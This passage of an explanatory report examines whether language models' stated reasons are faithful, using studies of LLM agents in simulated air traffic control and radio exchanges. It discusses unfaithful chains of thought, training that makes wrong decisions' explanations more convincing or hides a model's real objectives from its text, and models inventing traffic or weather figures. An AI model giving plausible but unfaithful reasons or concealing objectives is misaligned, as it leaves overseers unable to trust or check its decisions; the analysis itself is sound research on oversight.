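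Using an explanation as evidence that the system is sound in general is different, because the reader is predicting other decisions from the explanation of one. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares a system that relies on a shortcut to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended cues from the people around him. Someone who checked Hans's sums would have found them correct, and would have needed a faithful account of how he got them to learn that he'd fail without an audience. An engineer who wants to predict how the Delft agent will handle new traffic needs the same kind of account, and some reason to think the agent will use the same method again.

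Investigators can treat an AI system's stated reason as the cause of an accident only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the system's decision. Otherwise, they can treat it as a lead and rerun the system on the recorded inputs with the suspected factor changed. They have reason to keep even an unfaithful explanation, because if an air traffic controller read it and approved a descent, it is part of the cause of the controller's decision.

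### How much a convincing explanation proves

Suppose a reviewer reads each explanation and finds it convincing or not. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a decision is right once its explanation has convinced the reviewer: the probability that it was right beforehand, times the probability that a right decision comes with a convincing explanation, divided by the overall probability of a convincing explanation. The same formula holds for wrong decisions. Dividing one by the other removes the overall probability and leaves a simple relation between odds:

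odds that the decision is right, after reading = odds before reading × (share of right decisions with a convincing explanation ÷ share of wrong decisions with one)

The fraction in brackets measures the explanation's value as evidence. If explanations are equally convincing for right and wrong decisions, the fraction equals 1 and reading them doesn't help tell which decisions are right.

The following numbers are invented. Out of 100,000 decisions, 1% are wrong. The reviewer finds the explanation convincing for 95% of the right decisions and 80% of the wrong ones. A separate check passes 99% of the right decisions and 1% of the wrong ones.

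| | Right decisions | Wrong decisions | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 99,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Explanation convinces the reviewer | 94,050 | 800 | 0.84% |
| Explanation does not convince | 4,950 | 200 | 3.9% |
| Check passes the decision | 98,010 | 10 | 0.01% |
| Check fails the decision | 990 | 990 | 50% |

Reading the explanations reduces the share of errors among accepted decisions from 1% to about 0.84%, and the reviewer rejects about 25 good decisions for every bad one. The check reduces the share of errors to about 0.01%, and half of the decisions it rejects are bad. In the formula, a convincing explanation multiplies the odds that a decision is correct by about 1.2, and a passed check multiplies them by 99. Equaling one passed check would take 27 independent convincing explanations, and explanations from the same model are not independent.

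These results depend on the 80% figure. Errors among the convincing cases would fall to 0.1% only if explanations convinced the reviewer in just 9% or so of wrong decisions. A developer who trains a model to write explanations that reviewers like could easily raise that share, since the training would also make explanations of wrong decisions more convincing. The check's figures also depend on whether it covers every aircraft nearby.

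Faithfulness isn't strictly necessary for judging a single decision, because it does not appear in the formula. It can still change the values in the formula, because a faithful explanation of a foolish method is less likely to convince anyone. But it won't help if the model fails to detect an aircraft and faithfully reports the reasoning that led to the mistake.

### Four conditions for faithfulness

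Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a chain of thought to be a faithful explanation:

- Causal relevance means that each step matters to the answer. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and the model still gives the same answer, the step was irrelevant.
- Causal dependence means that the answer comes from the stated reasoning. Suppose someone adds the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the triangle problem. If the model works through Pythagoras and then answers 32 without mentioning the line, its answer came from somewhere else.
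- Completeness means that the reasoning discloses every factor that was critical to the answer.
- Soundness means that the reasoning meets the proper standards, such as logic or the law.

An engineer could test relevance in the Heron 21 case by changing the aircraft's passing distance in the model's chain of thought from two miles to 40 and letting the model continue. If it still issues the descent, that suggests the distance was irrelevant. But a model may reach an answer by two routes at once, in which case blocking one doesn't change the answer. Barez and colleagues also warn that edited text may be so unlike the model's own writing that the model behaves unpredictably.

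*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Camburu and colleagues, 2024) explains why it is not enough for a model's answer to depend on its stated reasoning. A model could use words differently from people, so the text could drive the answer and still misinform readers. Whether the reasoning must also be complete is more contentious. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that a chain of thought that omits a factor may be incomplete, like any summary, without being false. That is a fair defence of the model's honesty, but it does little to reassure an engineer if the omitted factor is the order in which the aircraft were listed.

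Soundness does not really belong with the other three conditions for faithfulness. Barez and colleagues concede that faithfulness doesn't strictly require it, because a model can reason badly, yet they call all four conditions jointly necessary. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition leaves soundness out, which is better because engineers need to know separately what the reasoning was and whether it was good.

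Relevance and dependence both concern the text's influence on the answer, so the Delft agent's closing summary, which comes after the commands, cannot meet either condition. A better test for such explanations, proposed in *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), is whether the cause of the decision also influences the computation that writes the explanation. According to the paper, a model could pass every behavioural test of faithfulness by naming the right cause simply because it is plausible, without its explanation ever drawing on the real cause.

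### How many researchers rely on the chain of thought

Barez and colleagues also surveyed how other researchers use chains of thought. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that mentioned the technique in their abstracts and had at least eight pages. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the papers, based on excerpts, into five levels, from no claim about interpretability to reliance on the chain of thought for safety or deployment. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or safety argument would fail if the chains of thought were unfaithful. Another 15.2% presented chains of thought as explanations but did not base a method or safety argument on them. The share that relied on them was 40% in medicine (14 of 35 papers), 38% in autonomous robots (14 of 37) and 23% in law and finance (3 of 13).

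The overall figure is probably too high. A human annotator classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the two agreed to within one level on 80. GPT-4o placed ten papers in the top two levels that the annotator did not, mostly because they used chains of thought within their methods without claiming that these explained anything. At its overall rate, GPT-4o would put only about 22 of 100 papers in those levels, so ten mistakes would inflate the figure considerably unless it also wrongly left out a similar number. Barez and colleagues did extra checks, by machine and by hand, on the papers in the three high-stakes fields, but there are few such papers. With 35 medical papers, the 40% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

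The survey also covers only what researchers write, not how hospitals or vehicle makers use the systems. Specialists in interpretability seem to be more careful. Of 276 papers that made interpretability a central goal, 20 used the chain of thought itself to achieve it.

### Models that people can read directly

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) would avoid the problem by not using black boxes for such decisions. Rudin defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin would instead use an interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, which a person can read directly.

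Rudin mainly criticises building a second model to explain the first. The second model cannot match the first everywhere, because then the first would be unnecessary. If the two agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong and the user doesn't know which. Even when the models agree, they may do so for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history.

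Only part of this argument applies to language models. A faithful explanation of one descent would not reproduce everything the model can do, so it could be accurate without making the model redundant. The point about the unreliable tenth does apply, and it is more serious in practice because a reader can't tell from the text which explanations are unfaithful.

Rudin also argues that black boxes often have no advantage in accuracy. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data. Rudin therefore suggests forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an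 interpretable model performs as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, makes the same proposal and puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys the black box. A milder version would only require companies to report how accurate the interpretable methods were.

Rudin's evidence on accuracy comes mainly from structured data with meaningful features. Aircraft positions, levels and speeds are data of this kind, and controllers already have tools that calculate conflicts from them. Under Rudin's rule, a company that wanted to use a language model to keep aircraft apart would have to show that no such calculation could do so as well. It would have a better case for using the model to interpret a pilot's unusual request, and could still leave separation to conventional software.

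There is currently a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in language models. Barez and colleagues describe models with most of their internal connections removed, which are easier to understand but perform worse, and which developers would have to make impractically large to match the performance of ordinary models. Interpretability also doesn't make a system safe. For example, the rule "Always send down the first aircraft on the list" is completely interpretable but unsafe.

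### Proven accuracy instead of explanation

Some medical ethicists take nearly the opposite position, that a good record in testing matters more than any explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure how lithium stabilises mood. Persuasive explanations, meanwhile, have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. On this view, choosing a less accurate system because its reasons are clearer will lead to more deaths. These ethicists argue that regulators should instead approve a system only for tasks on which trials have shown that it works, and keep auditing it afterwards.

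One reply is that a system that is accurate in a trial may not benefit patients in a clinic. Doctors may misread its output, or patients may not accept it, so a slightly less accurate system that they understand could do more good. This argument has some force when people use the output, but none when a system issues instructions by itself.

The objection that a model may rely on shortcuts is harder to answer. Rudin cites a neural network for reading X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the image, which identified the type of equipment. A network like that can do well in tests at one hospital and fail when the equipment changes. The Heron 21 model could likewise pass a trial by choosing the first aircraft listed, if the software happened to put the one that should descend there, and then fail after an update changed the order. Wider testing would catch the fault if the testers thought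 to shuffle the list. They could work out what to shuffle if they understood how the model decides, but its stated reasons provide that understanding only if those reasons are faithful.

Relying on testing alone is also a problem when failures are rare. If a system has a probability p of failing in each hour, and failures are independent, the chance of seeing none in n hours is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To show with 95% confidence that failures happen less than once in a billion hours, the rate for EASA's "extremely improbable" category, a developer would therefore need about three billion hours without a failure. No trial will run that long, so part of the case has to come from analysing the design, which engineers can do for a program that calculates distances but not yet for a large language model.

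The medical argument also assumes that people don't understand the thing they are intervening in. This is often true of disease but not of two aircraft on crossing tracks, where anyone can explain why 1,000 feet of vertical separation makes the descent safe. Air traffic control is closer to bridge building in this respect. Engineers expect a calculation about the bridge itself, but nobody needs to know how the designer thought of the design.

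### People misreport their reasons too

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold AI to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Evidence that people are less transparent than they seem goes back to Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They asked 52 passers-by in a shop to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked. The same thing happens in the Heron 21 fault, where an option's place on the list determines the choice but the explanation is about quality.

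Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people mostly infer their reasons from general ideas about what would plausibly cause such a choice. For several experiments, people who had only read a description made predictions very similar to what the participants reported about themselves. Inferring a reason this way gives the right answer when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, so a controller who tells Heron 21 to descend because of Plover 6 will probably report the reason correctly. Errors are more likely when the cause was odd, which is also when an investigator most needs the truth.

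The study has limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Position may have been only one of several causes of the shoppers' choices, and shoppers may have denied its influence to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the experiment concerns what caused the process of deciding, and so doesn't show that people misperceive the process itself. This may successfully defend introspection, but an investigator who asked those shoppers what caused their choices would still have got the wrong answer.

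Several writers accept that people are opaque but still want to treat machines differently. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a higher transparency standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation. Barez and colleagues point out that investigators can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, whereas people often rely on a model's chain of thought without checking it this way. They add that training can teach a model to keep its real objectives out of its text, and that engineers may inspect a model's internals in a way that nobody may inspect a person's.

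Giving a reason also has different effects for people and language models. A controller who explains a decision to a colleague is to some extent promising to act accordingly, and the colleague can complain if the next decision doesn't fit. In experiments, people tricked into defending a choice they hadn't made tended to stick to it later, which suggests that giving reasons influences later decisions. A language model's explanation affects its next decision only if the software includes that text in the next input.

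Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, gives the reply most relevant to licensing. Hill argues that human decision-making is opaque, but in ways that are similar from person to person, change slowly and have been observed for a very long time. AI systems differ from each other, change fast and may go wrong in ways no human would. Hill concludes that AI should be more transparent than people. The argument supports the broader conclusion that AI needs more evidence of some kind, which extra testing or independent checks might supply as well as transparency would.

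Air traffic controllers are licensed on their observed performance, not on how accurately they describe their thoughts. They train, pass examinations and handle real traffic under supervision, and they are reassessed throughout their careers. The licence also relies on extensive background knowledge about how people who perform this way behave later. An examiner may ask for the reason behind an instruction, but mainly to find out whether the trainee knows the rules. When a controller makes a mistake, colleagues, conflict alerts and the separation minima limit the damage.

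An examiner would have much less of that background knowledge about a language model that passed the same examination. The examiner can assume that a competent trainee won't start choosing aircraft by their place on a list, but has no such grounds for assuming this of the model. If one model worked in a hundred sectors, the same fault would affect all of them. However, developers can test a model far more extensively than a human candidate, by running it through millions of simulated conflicts, reversing every list and repeating the whole exercise. They would have to repeat these tests for each new version.

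## Simulator and transcript studies of language models as air traffic controllers

Researchers have started to give language models rough equivalents of the practical tests that human controllers take. In some studies, the model has to keep simulated aircraft apart. In others, it receives real radio calls, and researchers compare its replies with what the controllers said. The Delft study, which made the roadblock claim, used simulated aircraft.

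### The Delft agent

Andriuškevičius and Sun ran their agent in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator. BlueSky moves the aircraft and detects conflicts between pairs of them by projecting each aircraft forward at its present speed and direction. The agent's conflict tool returns the results, including the number of seconds until loss of separation. Conventional software therefore does the detection, which is the harder part of a controller's job, and the language model only has to choose an instruction that resolves a conflict the tool has reported.

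In the single-agent design, one model receives its role, the separation requirements, a short request from the user and a running log of its tool calls. The model sometimes gives reasons before its closing summary. In the thesis version of the study, Andriuškevičius and Sun print a message in which the model writes that FLIGHT1 and FLIGHT2 are in conflict and that turning FLIGHT1 from heading 000 to 030 will move them further apart. The same message contains the command. Another printed message contains only a tool call, so the design allows the model to give reasons before an action but doesn't require it to.

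The multi-agent design divides the work among three language-model agents, each with its own instructions. A planner studies the traffic and writes a plan in ordinary language. An executor turns the plan into simulator commands. A verifier then watches the traffic and, if a conflict remains, writes a new plan for the executor. Andriuškevičius and Sun separated the planner from the executor because rigid output formats can make a model reason worse. As a result, one model call gives the reasons and another issues the command. If the executor mistranslated the plan, the reasons would describe an instruction that no aircraft had received.

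Both designs can use an "experience library", a searchable store of notes on earlier conflicts. After each conflict, the system marks every command "Do" if it removed at least one conflict and "Don't" if it removed none. It also replaces absolute values with relative ones, so that "descend to 18,000 feet" becomes "descend by 2,000 feet". A language model then explains in writing why each command helped or failed. When a new conflict arises, the agent describes it, and the system searches the notes on conflicts with the same number of aircraft and the same geometry, then returns the one with the most similar description.

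The reasons in these notes are purely after-the-fact explanations, because the model is given the verdict and has to explain it. In one example, a 30-degree turn is labelled "Don't", and the model's explanation is that the turn did not change the converging path enough. The procedure does not check whether that is why the turn failed. The labels are also rough, since a command that removes one conflict and creates another still counts as a "Do". Andriuškevičius and Sun noticed that Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, tended to write inaccurate notes, and they kept only those written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

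### Results in 120 conflicts

Andriuškevičius and Sun first tested five models at five temperature settings on 12 conflicts, and based on the results chose GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B at a low temperature for the main test. For that test they generated 120 conflicts, 40 each with two, three and four aircraft. The aircraft approached each other head-on, at right angles, on close parallel tracks or toward a common point, and in every scenario they would collide if nobody acted.

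| Model | Set-up | Resolved | Loss of separation | Collision or near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One agent | 112 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | One agent with library | 119 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Three roles | 116 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | Three roles with library | 116 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B | One agent | 62 | 45 | 13 |
| Llama 3 70B | One agent with library | 91 | 23 | 6 |
| Llama 3 70B | Three roles | 115 | 3 | 2 |
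| Llama 3 70B | Three roles with library | 115 | 3 | 2 |

The last column covers every case in which two aircraft came within 300 metres of each other. With a smaller threshold, fast aircraft sometimes passed each other between two of the simulator's checks.

Llama 3 70B did much better when three agents with separate roles shared the work. Andriuškevičius and Sun attribute this to its small context window, which limits how much text the model can take in at once. GPT-4o gained little from the division. With three agents, it resolved four more conflicts than it did alone, but all four of its remaining failures were collisions or near misses.

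The library helped both models when they worked alone. Its notes can apparently be useful even if they don't accurately record why anything happened, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the written reasons from that of the lists of commands. It is also unclear from the conference paper how closely the stored conflicts resembled the 120 in the test.

One failure in 120 is an observed rate of 0.8%, but the true rate could be several times higher. Suppose the agent fails each conflict with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing at most one failure is then

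(1 − p)¹²⁰ + 120p(1 − p)¹¹⁹

One failure in 120 conflicts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 3.9%, or one conflict in 26. The failure came in a four-aircraft conflict, and for those 40 conflicts alone the upper limit is about 11%. If a sector had one such conflict an hour, a 3.9% failure rate would mean a loss of separation roughly once a day, and the observed rate would mean one every five days.

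The upper part of that range seems more likely because the 119 is the best of eight results, and the best of several noisy results usually overstates performance somewhat. The calculation also applies only to conflicts like those in the test. No scenario had more than four aircraft, and the simulated aircraft obeyed instructions at once. Since every scenario contained a real collision course, the test could not measure how often the agent would interfere with traffic that was already safe.

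In the agent's favour, the conflicts were urgent, and Andriuškevičius and Sun consider them extremely hard for human controllers, especially with more than two aircraft. However, they did not test any controllers on the same scenarios or, in the conference paper, compare the agent with a conventional program for resolving conflicts.

In the three-aircraft example, BlueSky first reports about 195 seconds until loss of separation. The aircraft positions in the printed log imply that about 150 seconds of simulated flight passed before the agent confirmed that no conflict remained. A controller who wanted to read and weigh the agent's reasons before each command would have had about 45 seconds in total to do so.

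### Two failures

Andriuškevičius and Sun print extracts from two failures. In one, Llama 3 70B works alone with three aircraft in conflict. In the log, FLIGHT1 is level at 22,500 feet, FLIGHT2 is descending to 23,000 feet and FLIGHT3 is at about 23,300 feet. The model sends FLIGHT3 down to 22,800 feet.

At that altitude, FLIGHT3 would be 300 feet above FLIGHT1 and 200 feet below FLIGHT2, but it needs to be 1,000 feet from each. Before the command it was about 800 feet above FLIGHT1, so the descent removes most of that separation. FLIGHT3 could have got 1,000 feet from both by climbing to 24,000 feet or descending to 21,500, though descending would have taken it through the other two aircraft's altitudes. A second command would still have been needed to separate FLIGHT1 and FLIGHT2, which were only 500 feet apart. The model had been given the altitudes, and its prompt included the separation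 requirement. The extract gives no reason for the command.

In the other failure, the planner gives plenty of reasons. It has four aircraft in conflict and proposes three changes:

- FLIGHT2 should climb to 36,200 feet, for vertical separation from FLIGHT1 and FLIGHT3.
- FLIGHT3 should descend to 32,200 feet, for vertical separation from FLIGHT1 and FLIGHT2.
- FLIGHT4 should climb to 36,200 feet, for more separation from FLIGHT1 and a different altitude from FLIGHT3.

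The four aircraft make six pairs, and the planner's reasons cover five of them. They omit FLIGHT2 and FLIGHT4, which the plan puts at the same altitude, 36,200 feet. Andriuškevičius and Sun note that this would later cause a new conflict, and that agents often failed to foresee conflicts created by their own solutions.

The planner's statement about FLIGHT3 is true, since FLIGHT3 would be 4,000 feet below both FLIGHT2 and FLIGHT4. A reader who checked each sentence in turn might well approve the plan. The reasons may even be faithful, if the model compared the five pairs and never considered the sixth.

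The written plan is still of some use here, because a reader who compares the three altitudes will see 36,200 twice and can then ask about the pair that the text leaves out. But the reader would be checking the commands, and a few lines of code could do that just as well by subtracting the altitudes of every pair. The plan's phrase "reducing the risk of collision" adds nothing to that check.

### What the Delft study shows about explanations

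The abstract of the Delft paper calls the ability to give "human-level text explanations" the most important result, but Andriuškevičius and Sun scored only whether the aircraft stayed apart. The conference paper reports no ratings of the explanations by controllers or anyone else, so it doesn't establish how plausible they are, and it includes no measure of whether they are faithful.

The results also give some reason to doubt that having an explanation indicates a good decision. The single-agent design ends with a summary whichever model runs it, but it resolved 119 conflicts with GPT-4o and the library and only 62 with Llama 3 70B and no library. Llama's summaries might still have served as a warning if they were noticeably worse after its failures, but the conference paper doesn't compare the summaries of successes with those of failures.

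The study shows that a general-purpose model from 2024 could resolve most conflicts in a simple simulation when conventional software found them first. This is evidence about performance, but the claim about the roadblock also needs evidence about explanations.

### Replaying a real flight

BlueSky accepts short commands such as "HDG AB112 225", but a controller also has to talk to pilots. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on the radio exchanges of a real flight. A small Cessna left Palo Alto, California, flew around San Francisco Bay and returned. The researchers transcribed the exchanges as 36 turns, each consisting of a pilot's call and the controller's reply. The models received the pilot's calls one at a time and had to answer as the controller.

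The researchers used five prompts, ranging from a few lines about the controller's role to a detailed script. Half of the runs included a transcript of a different flight as an example. In half of the runs, the model's own replies stayed in the conversation. In the other half, before each next turn, the researchers replaced the model's reply with what the real controller had said. With three repetitions, this made 9 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 540 conversations and 19,440 replies.

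The main automatic score was ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts, allowing gaps, and divides twice its length by their total number of words. Identical texts score 1. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the example transcript and the real controllers' earlier replies, averaged 0.31.

The score is a poor measure of safety, because safe replies can score low and unsafe ones can score high. Near the end of the flight, the pilot tells Palo Alto Tower that this will be a full-stop landing. The real controller answers in 20 words, mostly about the aircraft ahead. Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google, answers "Cessna 715 Mike Tango, taxi to the run-up via zulu", which is a ground instruction to an aircraft still in the air. Six words match the real reply in order: the four-word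 call sign, "to" and "the". If "run-up" counts as two words, the score is 2 × 6 ÷ (11 + 20) = 0.39, which is higher than the best average in the study.

GPT-5.4 mini answered the same call correctly, clearing the aircraft to land on runway 31. A human expert and an AI judge both gave the answer full marks. But it shares only five words with the real reply, so the same formula gives it 2 × 5 ÷ (9 + 20) = 0.34, which is lower than the unsafe answer's score.

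When Ghazanfari and colleagues ranked the nine models by average ROUGE-L score, the order closely matched the AI judge's (a correlation of 0.93). For individual replies, the correlation fell to about 0.5 with the judge and 0.34 with the human expert. A developer might use ROUGE-L to choose between models, but it can't show whether a particular instruction is safe to send.

### Sounding right and being right

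The AI judge, GPT-5.5, gave marks from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. Across the nine models, it gave about 4.1 for both call sign use and brevity, but about 2.1 for operational correctness. The best model, GPT-5.4, got 4.24 for call signs and 2.86 for correctness. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that the models sound like controllers without reliably making the right decisions, and they recommend keeping current models out of the control loop.

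The judge saw only the 25 replies closest to the real ones in each combination of model and settings, which should have favoured the models. The human expert was more generous, though, giving a sample of 180 replies an average of 3.79 for correctness, against the judge's 2.89. Both scored correctness lowest of the seven criteria, but this agreement is weaker evidence because there was only one expert, who could see the judge's marks.

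The judge and the expert disagreed about one reply that is particularly relevant to stated reasoning. In it, Gemma 2 9B told the pilot about traffic inbound to a runway, although nobody had mentioned any. The judge gave the reply 1 out of 5 overall, and the expert gave it 5 on every criterion, including whether it avoided making things up. One case proves little, but it is consistent with the researchers' worry that people listen less critically to something that sounds professional.

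The experiment was also unfair to the models because they had no radar picture, and so no information about the aircraft ahead that the real controller described. Some of the low marks must reflect this missing information rather than poor judgement, and a model connected to live data might make much better decisions. Ghazanfari and colleagues similarly argue that further progress will come from live data rather than longer prompts.

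Longer prompts lowered scores. With the example transcript and the model's own replies in the conversation, the shortest prompt averaged 0.244 on ROUGE-L and the most detailed one 0.159. With the detailed prompt, models often answered "Roger" when the pilot needed an instruction, and each "Roger" in the conversation made another more likely. Replacing the model's replies with the real controllers' replies raised the detailed prompt's score to 0.224.

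The prompt is probably partly to blame. It prescribes a bare "Roger" for about fifteen kinds of call, and it contradicts itself in one case. When the pilot reports "Ident", the script requires "Roger", but the closing instruction requires a clearance through San Francisco's airspace. The result is therefore weak evidence against detailed rules in general and better evidence that a model's own earlier text can mislead it. That risk also matters for an agent that keeps its explanations in its working log.

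Correct text in the conversation also led models to invent figures. The real controllers often mentioned wind and air pressure, and models that had just read those values began to include made-up ones. The judge's score for avoiding invented details fell from 2.9 to 2.4.

All five prompts told the models to produce only the radio message, so the study contains thousands of decisions but no stated reasons for them. It is still relevant to the question about explanations, because it provides evidence that models can reproduce the language of a profession more easily than the judgement behind it.

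### Understanding the message

A system that misunderstands a radio message can reason well from the wrong facts. In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, Chang, Guleria and colleagues (2026) tested how well models understood 1,000 messages from ground control at Singapore's Changi Airport. For each message, a model had to identify the action (such as taxi, hold or give way) and the relevant details (such as the call sign, taxiway or runway).

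An ordinary accuracy score treats a missed greeting and a missed runway as equally bad. To avoid this, the researchers asked five licensed controllers from Beijing's airport to rate how dangerous it would be to get each kind of detail wrong. Call signs received a weight of 1.00, runways 0.95, other vehicles 0.65 and greetings 0.05. A message's score is

type factor × (total weight of the critical details the model got right ÷ total weight of all the critical details)

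The type factor is 1 if the model identified the action correctly. Otherwise it is 0 for high-risk actions, 0.4 for medium-risk ones and 0.8 for low-risk ones.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average score, 0.69. Even this score can overstate how well a model understood an instruction. An instruction to give way has two critical details, the call sign and the vehicle to give way to. With the weights above, a model that got the call sign right but the vehicle wrong would score 1.00 ÷ 1.65, or 0.61, even though an aircraft that acted on the model's reading would give way to the wrong vehicle.

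Chang and colleagues therefore also used a strict score, which gives credit only if the action and every critical detail are right. GPT-5.1 did best, with 42% of messages fully correct. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.86 on a conventional measure of how well it picked out details, but got only 26% of messages fully correct.

The researchers then used speech recognition software to transcribe the audio recordings and had GPT-4o mini interpret the transcripts. Its strict score was 0.16 on clean transcripts and 0.00 with every speech recogniser they tried. GPT-4o mini was one of the weaker models in the test, so this result doesn't show how well a stronger model would interpret the same garbled text. The other scores may also somewhat understate how well the models understood the messages, because the models had no training on the labelling scheme and may have made some errors for that reason.

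If a model misidentified the runway named in a message, even a faithful explanation of its next instruction would not reveal the error to someone who hadn't heard the recording.

### Control without reasons

Two other groups trained small models to control simulated aircraft and had them output only decisions. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (March 2026) concerns delivery drones. At each step, a model reads a description of a drone and its two nearest neighbours ahead, and outputs "accelerate", "hold" or "decelerate". The researchers wrote if-then rules for choosing among these actions, ran the rules in BlueSky to produce about 38,000 examples, and trained Qwen-Math-7B, a 2024 model, to imitate the examples.

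The model chose the same action as the rules in 27% of test cases before training and 88% afterwards. The results were weaker when it controlled ten drones in traffic with others that followed the rules directly. In three test scenarios, 77%, 62% and 52% of its drones finished without a near collision, up from 12%, 20% and 5% before training. A drone makes many decisions on each flight, so a fairly low error rate per decision can still produce a high failure rate per flight.

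The researchers describe the resulting policies as interpretable, but they limited the output to 10 tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves room for little more than an action. They did this partly for speed. The model took about 0.2 seconds to give a short answer for one drone, and the delay grew in proportion to the number of drones and the length of the answer. Thirty drones would need about six seconds per round, and a written chain of thought would multiply that. The part of this system that a person can read is the set of rules behind the training data. An engineer who accepts Rudin's argument for interpretable models would ask why the drones don't simply follow those rules.

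In *Towards Naturalistic Human-Machine Teaming with LLM Agents*, Xue, Verma and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center designed a team of agents that would talk to each other in ordinary language. They built two of the agents, including a translator that turns requests such as "lower the altitude of the colliding aircraft" into commands for the BlueSky simulator. The best version of the translator, which made several calls to Qwen2.5 7B, translated 71% of requests correctly, compared with 43% for a single call. If such a translator sits between a planner and the aircraft, nobody can judge the command from the planner's reasons alone.

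In the other study, a language model steers an aircraft past five others toward a target. Conventional software detects the conflicts, and the model picks one of five headings, from a 45-degree left turn to a 45-degree right turn. The model is GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which the researchers trained by trial and error. Its success rate over 1,000 simulated flights rose from 65.9% to 94.8%. A plain neural network with about 12,000 adjustable values reached 96.1% with the same training method and made fewer unnecessary turns. The abstract gives 96.1% as the language model agent's success rate, but the results section gives it as the plain network's.

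Xue and colleagues argue that language models could make interaction with controllers more transparent. But in their test, they prompted GPT-2 only for its decision, a number between −1 and 1. They also tested the two agents separately and left connecting them for future work. On this task, the language model performed no better than a much smaller network, and the study did not test whether it was more transparent.

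### When the model does write its reasoning

In *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports*, Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026) had six models classify 94 test scenarios as normal or dangerous and give a one-sentence reason for each answer. The researchers wrote the scenarios for Half Moon Bay in California, an airport without a control tower, where pilots announce their positions to each other by radio. The models judged each scenario after the event, from the weather report and a transcript of the calls. The researchers suggest showing the reasons directly to pilots, but only the classifications counted toward the main results.

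GPT-5.4 missed none of the 63 dangerous scenarios in its best run, but it raised false alarms in 10 of the 31 normal ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed two dangerous scenarios and raised two false alarms. Even with no misses in 63 cases, the true miss rate could be nearly 5% at 95% confidence. Real radio traffic is also messier than scenarios written for a test.

In half of the study's conditions, the models had to reason step by step before classifying. The table shows some of the effects of this requirement on macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to the normal and dangerous classes.

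| Model and number of worked examples in the prompt | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, six examples | 0.889 | 0.952 |
| GPT-5.4, no examples | 0.672 | 0.672 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no examples | 0.964 | 0.700 |
| Mistral 7B, six examples | 0.877 | 0.300 |

Mistral 7B missed nearly all of the dangers after writing out its reasoning. The two large drops in performance were in small models from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved in all three conditions, so newer models may make better use of the extra text. Still, developers can't assume that a system is safer because it reasons in writing before it acts, and they have to measure the effect for each model and each prompt.

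### The age of the models

Most of the models in these studies were already old when the papers appeared.

| Study | Models, by year of release | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Andriuškevičius and Sun | 2023: Mixtral 8x7B. 2024: GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 | Given, not scored |
| Xue and colleagues | 2019: GPT-2. 2024: Qwen2.5, Llama 3 | Not requested |
| *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* | 2024: Qwen-Math-7B | Not requested |
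| Chang and colleagues | 2024: GPT-4o mini. 2025: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, Qwen3, Grok 4.1 Fast | Not requested |
| Darrell and colleagues | 2024: GPT-4o, Qwen2.5, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2. 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro. 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One sentence, not in the main scores |
| Ghazanfari and colleagues | 2023: Mixtral 8x7B. 2024: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2. 2026: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ruled out by the prompts |

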